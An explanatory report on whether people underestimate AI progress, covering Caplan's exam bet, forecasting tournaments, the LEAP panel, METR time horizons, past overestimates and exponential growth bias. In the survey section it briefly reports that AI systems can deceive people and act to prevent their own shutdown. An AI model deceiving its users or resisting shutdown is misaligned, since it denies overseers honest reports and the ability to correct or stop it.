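# Why people underestimate the pace of AI progress, and how good the explanations are

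## What it means to underestimate AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things people do by thinking, such as playing chess, translating a letter or writing a program. Some of these abilities came decades later than researchers promised, and others came years before anyone expected them. Since late 2022, when the company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, many writers have argued that people mostly expect too little of AI, and continue to do so after being proved wrong. Most of these writers also offer an explanation, usually a psychological one.

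Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, provides a well-documented case. He gave ChatGPT the midterm exam from his autumn 2022 course in labour economics, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he bet $500 against Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Barnett wins if, by 30 January 2029, an AI of his choice gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, with Caplan as the grader. A 2023 headline in The Guardian described Caplan's betting record up to then: *This economist won every bet he made on the future*.

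About three months later OpenAI released GPT-4, and a reader gave it the same exam. It scored 73 out of 100, where 60 earned an A, and would have come fourth in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. He first suspected that GPT-4 had seen his published answers in its training text, but its result on a new exam made that unlikely. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90, where 50 earned an A. Caplan did not concede the bet, because it required five A's and he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

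The case is less clear-cut than people who retell it tend to suggest. In April 2023 an economist at the University of Rochester set GPT-4 nine questions from recent final exams in a second-year course. *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports that it scored 4 out of 90, though another economist gave the same model an A at around the same time. Researchers call such unevenness the "jagged frontier", and The Decoder (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, noted that it persists in much stronger systems. The case also became famous because the sceptic lost, so it is not evidence of how often sceptics lose.

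The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) claims that people repeatedly underestimate the pace of AI progress, and that this is an example of "exponential blindness". The first claim is empirical. It means that judgements of AI fall below what people later measure more often, or by more, than they exceed it. The second claim is causal, that a particular habit of mind produces the shortfall. In this report, "underestimation" means only the shortfall, whatever its cause. Disliking AI, or doubting that it is good for anyone, does not count as underestimating it.

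### Three errors that look alike

Caplan was wrong about how soon ChatGPT's grade would change. He knew how good it was in January 2023, because he had marked its paper himself, and the D he gave it was fair.

Other people are wrong about the systems that already exist. In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, Carlini (2023) wrote that most people who speak confidently about the limits of language models (systems like ChatGPT that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) seem not to know what current ones can do. This was only his impression, but he built a quiz so that readers could test themselves. Survey evidence is a little firmer. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults what AI could already do. Only 24% judged at least 12 of 16 items correctly, while 61% got between 8 and 11 right and 15% got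 seven or fewer. These scores don't measure underestimation alone, because respondents also lost points for crediting AI with genuine emotions or the ability to run a successful company. Two individual items show underestimation more clearly. Just under half of respondents knew that AI systems can deceive people, and fewer knew that systems can act to prevent their own shutdown.

Experts also underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Most of them expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting only after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team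 by April 2025. The institute presents this as experts underrating current systems. But it also says that AI reached some of the thresholds in the months after the survey, so at least part of the error seems to be, like Caplan's, a forecast that was too slow.

People also fail to notice progress that has already happened. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, New Scientist wrote that its modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects these and similar headlines. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* attributes the impression to companies now releasing models so often that each step is small. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, was more careful than the headlines. In *GPT-5 hot take*, he granted good progress on many fronts but denied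 a giant leap, pointing out that a rival model, Grok 4, beat GPT-5 on one test of abstract puzzles. He was comparing GPT-5 with its competitors that summer, and someone who compares it with GPT-4 can reach a different conclusion without either of them being wrong.

A writer who says people underestimate AI progress may mean any of three errors, and each needs different evidence. We can check a forecast only once its date arrives. We can check a belief about today's systems by testing them, and a sense that little has changed by looking at records of what earlier systems could do. The causes may differ too. For example, trouble understanding compound growth could distort someone's forecast without affecting their view of current chatbots.

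### How to measure the change

Researchers usually measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score AI systems. Once the best systems score near the maximum, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, and researchers say that it has saturated. This makes it hard to compare GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a single benchmark. Epoch AI found that most benchmarks on which GPT-3 had a non-trivial score were saturated before GPT-5 was released. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Equal gains in percentage points also need not be equal gains in ability, since, as Epoch AI acknowledges, going from 90% to 95% may be harder, and mean more, than going from 50% to 55%.

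METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures them on a scale with no fixed maximum. Its researchers establish how long skilled people need for each of many tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people need. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The hour refers to the person's working time, not the model's, and the model fails too often to be relied on for tasks of that length. The measure is also limited by the choice of tasks, because a set with few long tasks provides little information about a model that completes nearly all of the set.

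Because horizons are lengths of time, one can divide them. By Epoch AI's comparison GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Those ratios give a doubling time, the period in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. If a quantity grows by a factor *r* in *t* months, then

doubling time = *t* / log₂ *r*

GPT-4 came about 33 months after GPT-3 and improved on it by a factor of 36 on METR's measure. That is 5.2 doublings, or one every 6.4 months. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, with 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. By this measure, the pace between generations had not slowed when headlines announced a slowdown. The calculation uses only the end points, so it cannot show whether progress sped up or slowed down in between, and it is only as representative as METR's tasks.

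A superforecaster is someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its generalists for their results in geopolitical tournaments, and skill at predicting elections and wars may or may not carry over to predicting AI benchmark scores.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary. Bryson Gillette asked about "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. A survey of forecasters by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, used the much stricter "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. A person could sensibly give dates decades apart for the two. Nobody can score these forecasts yet either, so we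 can't tell whether someone who says 2050 is underestimating progress.

### Capability, adoption and impact

All of these instruments measure capability, which is what AI systems can do in tests. Adoption is how many people and firms use the systems, and how much. Impact is what changes as a result in output, jobs or daily life. People arguing about AI often switch between the three, as Caplan did. His 95% referred to technologies that disappoint in use, which is a claim about impact, but his bet was about exam grades, which measure capability. AI could get A's on all his midterms and still disappoint in use, so even an accurate base rate would have been poor support for his bet.

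The same people can be right about AI capabilities and wrong about adoption. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people had made for the AI Digest. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the questionnaire explains some of that miss, though Epoch AI thinks it doesn't explain all of it. Revenue is only a rough proxy for adoption, but these forecasters underestimated it even though they were unusually bullish.

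Forecasters have also overestimated AI, as they did when predicting how much language models would help novices in a biology lab. A trial in 2025 gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with internet access alone and some with language models as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the outcome. Their median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would finish all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference well within chance. Yet a different group of specialists had underestimated progress on a virology test by years. The two groups answered different questions, and the trial used models from mid-2025, so these results don't show whether later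 models help more. They do show that a claim that experts underestimate AI needs to specify what the experts were predicting.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that on simple tasks people underestimate even their own use of AI, and overestimate what they gain from it. In its experiments, almost no participants said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of them then did.

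### Explaining an error that may not be one

A psychological explanation of a mistake presupposes that there is a mistake. The writer C. S. Lewis complained that modern debaters assume an opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining how he came to be so silly. He called this habit Bulverism, after an imaginary inventor. In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), he compares a system of thought to a sum. We can find out whether the total is right only by working through the sum, not by guessing what the person who did it was hoping for. If we find an error, it is then fair to ask what caused it.

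A belief with a disreputable cause may still be true. Someone who expects AI to stall because the alternative frightens them could be right about the stall. Lewis granted that all beliefs have causes, and counted reasons as a special kind of cause. He objected that the Bulverist "tries to show that the other man has causes and not reasons" (quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017).

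Both camps in the AI debate attribute their opponents' views to psychological errors. Before GPT-4, Caplan wrote that enthusiasm for AI looked like "mass hysteria", and the enthusiasts turned out to be right about his exam. The Foundation for American Innovation cites a University of Pennsylvania preprint as an example of exponential blindness. In the preprint, the researchers argued that METR's data followed an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, rather than an exponential. That is a reason to doubt the exponential trend, though it may be a bad one. The foundation answers with evidence that two new models kept to the trend on the day the preprint came out, and the diagnosis of blindness adds nothing to that evidence.

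An explanation that survives this caution still has to earn its place, and the sections on the individual explanations put three questions to each:

1. Does the mechanism exist? Researchers should have found it somewhere, in experiments or in careful records, and not only in an anecdote.
2. Has anyone shown it at work in judgements of AI? A bias in estimates of savings or epidemics may or may not carry over.
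3. Does it predict underestimation, and not merely error? People who judge a technology by their first encounter will underrate it after a clumsy chatbot and overrate it after a dazzling demonstration. Such a mechanism explains a one-sided record only if clumsy chatbots were the more common introduction.

Popular accounts rarely keep the candidates apart. farooqarahim (2026), in *Human Amnesia Is Blinding Us to AI's Speed*, runs from compound growth to retreating tests to quick normalisation within one essay, although he does grant that some tests deserved replacing and that institutions really are slow to absorb new tools. Taken singly, the candidates are these:

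- People predict too little growth when a quantity grows by a constant percentage, so they extend AI's recent gains in something close to a straight line.
- People stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, so that no achievement ever seems to bring AI closer.
- A bad experience with an early or weak version fixes an opinion that later versions never get the chance to change.
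- People hold false beliefs about how technologies spread, and take slow adoption for a sign of weak capability or expect every delay of the past to repeat itself.
- Users grow accustomed to each improvement within weeks and judge the next one against a standard that has already risen.
- Earlier promises that failed, from flying cars to household robots, have taught people to discount new ones.

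## What the forecasting record shows

All of these explanations rest on the assumption that AI forecasts have been too low. To check this, we need dated, numerical forecasts made before anyone knew the results. One early set comes from 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, began a series of forecasting contests on benchmark scores. Forecasters in the first contest expected the best AI system to score about 13% on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, by mid-2022, but the actual score was about 50%.

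### The tournament of 2022

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, because it wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. By mid-2025 events had settled 38 of the 172 questions, and the institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

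Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities below, which participants gave to results that AI systems later achieved. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages of text, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school pupils in which AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

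| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A 10% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens. When four out of four such events happen, the forecasts are harder to defend. But these four weren't independent, because they all resulted from rapid improvement in language models, so they are probably closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

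The superforecasters who underestimated AI progress also overestimated progress in climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists' forecasts were less accurate on both, at $3.50 per kilogram and 0.60 million tonnes.

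So these forecasters had no general habit of underrating new technology. If a dislike of change or a belief that inventions usually disappoint lowered their AI forecasts, we need to explain why it didn't also lower their hydrogen forecasts. The climate figures also make the specialists' better showing on AI less impressive. In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which helped them where progress was fast and hurt them where it was slow. Their lead on the AI benchmarks could therefore reflect real insight into AI or ordinary enthusiasm for their own subject.

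Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public. Yet neither group's individual forecasters beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A no-change rule could still do badly on AI, and on MATH it would have been terrible. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the extended trend.

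### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey about 2025 were a different crowd. Most had found it through the website's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes:

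| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human experts' standard) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
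| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This group did well on the benchmarks. Their forecasts were almost exactly right on two, seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and Cybench. But OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best known score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to 24%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their forecasts after the announcement. Most of them therefore had to predict how far FrontierMath scores would climb from 24%, which is much easier than forecasting from 2%.

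Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations that came with the Cybench forecasts. Some people ignored the trend and reasoned only that the benchmark was hard. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking because such scores would invite scrutiny. This second group may have misjudged what companies would disclose rather than what AI could do. On SWE-bench Verified, people forecast scores that were too high, for reasons Epoch AI still considers sound, such as the effort companies put into that benchmark.

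Many respondents forecast revenue by assuming it would keep doubling or tripling each year. Even tripling the correct starting figure, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise from "medium" to "high" its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Some respondents overestimated public concern, expecting job losses and safety worries to push AI up the list of national problems, but it stayed far down the list for nearly everyone in America.

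The survey was a poor guide to whose long-range views deserve trust. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions also had no significant correlation with beliefs about existential risk. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise sharply and still give a late date for AGI if they think benchmarks capture little of what human workers do.

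### Experts, superforecasters and the public

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that in the first three rounds, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. For instance, 23% of experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, compared with 6% of the public.

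The gap was widest on a question about long tasks. Alongside its 50% time horizon, METR publishes an 80% horizon, which is the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's median dates for an 80% horizon of eight hours as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

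When that survey opened in April 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching eight hours takes log₂(8 / 1.5), or about 2.4, doublings. The public's date therefore implies a doubling time of more than four years, and even the superforecasters' date implies about one year. METR's 50% horizons doubled roughly every six months between GPT-3 and GPT-5, so the public's date would be right only if progress slowed enormously. The trend may yet slow down, and none of the three dates has arrived, so the forecasts can't be scored yet.

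The panel also forecast the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026, and all three groups' medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Experts also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the set contained just 15 problems. According to a note at the foot of the post, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that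 none of those models had solved. The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but the test is too small to establish by how much.

Scoring forecasts before their dates can exaggerate underestimation. For a quantity that only rises, like a record score, events in 2026 can show that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but nothing can show that it was too high until 2030 is over. Anyone who scores a batch of such forecasts halfway through will find underestimates and no overestimates, even if the forecasters have no bias. The tournament's benchmark questions and the AI Digest survey largely avoid this problem because they had fixed end dates, but the LEAP results so far mostly don't.

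The same caution applies to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which gives the most sweeping verdict on the recent record. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by LEAP's groups, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most of the panel, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but scores reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

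Todd has a stake in the answer because he published an article in March 2025 arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He still reports evidence on the other side. Most forecasters expected little visible effect on GDP or employment by now, and he agrees that they were right. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

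People have also tried to predict how soon AI would become good at forecasting. In October 2025 the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. LEAP's panel later estimated when AI would beat a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark, with median estimates of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. By July 2026 an analysis by the institute suggested that AI had caught up with superforecasters, and in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting competition, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

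Cowen's estimate looks much better than Silver's, although the contest isn't quite over. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a match between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance, and took the top four individual places. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points.

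In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes what the ForecastBench milestone would mean. It notes that many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. It adds that the human baseline dates from 2024, and that new AI systems are tested every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. Several superforecasters who gave an early date made these points at the time. They were predicting a benchmark score, so we can't infer from their early dates that they think highly of the AI systems.

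### Changing dates

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. The panel used a scale on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

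Whatever led experts and superforecasters to change their forecasts between mid-2025 and spring 2026 had little effect on the public's. This doesn't prove the public wrong, because nobody knows what AI's impact will be in 2040. In 2022 superforecasters expected less of AI than experts did, but by 2026 they gave earlier median dates than the experts for eight-hour tasks and for AGI.

Forecasters on the LEAP panel still expected AGI to be decades away. LEAP defines AGI as a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

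A longer series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It asks them by what year high-level machine intelligence will have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's article on the latest round, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

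A forecaster who has already taken everything known into account should be as likely to move their next forecast later as earlier. Three moves in the same direction, adding up to 19 years, suggest that the earlier forecasts were too late, at least in the later respondents' judgment. But only 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. The wording of the question also matters more than the trend. When the same survey asked when machines could automate every *occupation*, instead of every task, the median was 2098, which is 56 years later for what many people would consider the same event.

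The researchers were probably badly wrong about one narrower milestone. Todd notes that in the same survey, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, but mathematicians have yet to validate it, which could take years.

### A question with no low option

LEAP has also drawn criticism for how it asks about progress. One question asks panelists to consider which of three scenarios for 2030, "slow", "moderate" or "rapid", will best match reality. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, write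 a song as good as a major label's, and run a robot that makes coffee in some homes. A panelist who expects AI to stall has no scenario to choose, and the label "slow" may lead other panelists to treat all that progress as the minimum.

One of the survey's designers replied that "best matching" also covers outcomes below the slow scenario, and that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. The designer added that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Panelists therefore disagreed about how good AI is today, so the question measured both their views on that and how fast they think AI will improve.

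The second objection in the same post was more technical, and it succeeded. The survey asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Someone who expected 30% of the panel to choose "slow" would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure of that share. The average expert's answer of 23% for the rapid scenario was therefore a prediction of its vote share. The institute had reported these predicted shares as probabilities, and it corrected the wording by early December 2025.

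Neither objection applies to LEAP's questions about benchmarks or dates. If the scenarios did pull answers upwards, panelists actually expect even less progress than they reported, so any underestimation would be larger.

### When the public expects more

LEAP's ordering, with the public at the bottom, doesn't hold everywhere. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the public and the AI experts both gave somewhat more weight to rapid progress by 2030 than the superforecasters did. The four groups' answers were fairly similar overall, and people within each group disagreed a lot. This survey also offered three scenarios, which may again have anchored the answers, perhaps most of all for people who don't follow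 the field and had only the scenarios to guide them.

A ranking on one kind of question may not hold for another. Someone with no view about 80% time horizons might answer 2037 because it sounds far enough away, then choose "rapid" on another question because AI is often in the news. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala concluded in 2012, from a collection of past predictions, that experts and amateurs predict the same dates. That conclusion is no help here, because Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet mistake, and both men agreed.

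### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The record since 2021 consists mostly of underestimates, but overestimates have a much longer history in AI. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Both predictions were wrong by decades, even though Simon was closely involved in the research.

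Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, made a narrower prediction in 2016. He said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists are still in demand, and Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Even a correct forecast of that capability wouldn't have justified his advice, which assumed that the profession would disappear, because radiologists do much more than look at images. In the same period, many forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive proved too early.

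Some recent forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. In early 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses human thinking across a wide range of tasks by 2027. In February 2026 the project judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as it had expected, and moved its forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Todd cites a later update that puts progress at 70–90% of the expected pace.

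*AI 2027* underestimated revenue, though. It forecast that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, also had mixed results with their individual forecasts for the AI Digest. Both finished in the top tenth of the leaderboard, but their worst forecasts were on RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges.

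Between 2025 and 2026, forecasters on Metaculus also pushed back their date for "weakly general AI." They could reverse this change, and it doesn't show which date is right, but it counts against the idea that informed people only move their dates earlier.

Company leaders have made the boldest forecasts, and most of their deadlines haven't passed. The Forecasting Research Institute collected several. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk of xAI wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single person by the end of 2025. AI had not done so by then, and four months later the best model on METR's 80% measure still failed one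 in five software tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said the industry was six to twelve months from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish, a window that closes in January 2027. Todd writes that a reader who took such claims of "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. This rule is generous to the leaders, since their dates can be wrong by a factor of three under it. It also means that the leaders, who have the most obvious motive to exaggerate, came closer on capabilities than many people without one.

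### Who was wrong about what

Superforecasters and specialists have both underestimated benchmark scores since 2021, and in the 2022 tournament the superforecasters underestimated them by more. Enthusiasts who answered a one-year survey were about right on benchmarks. The public's forecasts were usually the lowest, though most of them can't be checked yet. Nearly everyone, including the enthusiasts, underestimated revenue, and Todd found that the panel also slightly underestimated AI's share of work tasks.

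For larger claims, the errors are mostly overestimates. *AI 2027* and at least one company leader gave dates for human-level AI that were too early, as Simon had. Forecasters also expected more public concern than there has been, and expected AI to help novices in the laboratory more than it has. They correctly expected little effect on the economy so far. There is a separate dispute about AI's future economic effects. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about these mainly because they disagree about what very capable systems would do to an economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon such systems will come.

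Any explanation for underestimation has to account for the superforecasters, who were among the people who missed by the most in 2022. The institute had selected them for their good judgement, so gullibility or innumeracy can't explain their errors. They also changed their minds more than the experts did after seeing the evidence.

Part of the shortfall may need no psychological explanation. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue or fall back to the older trend, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the two. This was sensible, but it produces forecasts that are too low when faster progress continues and too high when it fades. During a few years of acceleration, we should therefore expect repeatedly low forecasts from careful people who couldn't know that the acceleration would last.

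## Poor intuition for exponential growth

Todd was undecided between two growth rates. The most popular explanation for low AI forecasts is that people make a cruder mistake and don't account for compounding at all.

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by a constant percentage in every equal period, so that it always takes the same time to double. If *x*(0) is its starting size and *d* is its doubling time, then its size after time *t* is

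*x*(*t*) = *x*(0) · 2^(*t*/*d*)

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how much an exponentially growing quantity will grow. In its simplest form, a person adds the same amount each period instead of multiplying by the same factor. Suppose something starts at 1 and doubles every year. It gains 1 in the first year, so a person making this mistake expects it to gain 1 every year after that.

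| Years | Straight-line guess | Actual size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |

After two years the guess is 25% too low, which looks like an ordinary forecasting error, but after ten years it is 99% too low. Someone who forecasts this way gets little early warning that the method is bad.

### The air-pollution experiment

In 1975, the psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the founding experiment on intuition for exponential growth. Participants saw an air pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five consecutive years, and some had to predict intuitively its value five years later (Teichman and Zamir, *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, 2022). Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so at the same rate the answer is about 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants gave less than half the correct figure,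 and two-thirds gave less than a tenth.

*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives a formula for the shortfall. According to this formula, people shown a quantity that multiplies by e^*b* each year extend the series as if it multiplied by α · e^(β*b*). β is the share of the growth rate that they take into account, and a perfect forecaster would have a β of 1. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. If α is 1, a β of 0.20 makes the doubling time seem five times as long as it is. Someone with those values would predict a pollution index of about 400.

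Participants differed mainly in α. Those who did better picked from a range of larger numbers, whatever growth the series showed, and were no more sensitive to the growth rate than the others. Similarly, a person might give a respectable forecast of AI progress because they tend to pick large numbers.

Longer series don't help either, as Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. People do better when a series shrinks exponentially instead of growing. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht shrinking series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, where the right answer five years on is 3. The median student's β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students were about right. The researchers suggested, for example, replacing population growth with the land available per person,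 or rising prices with the petrol a dollar buys.

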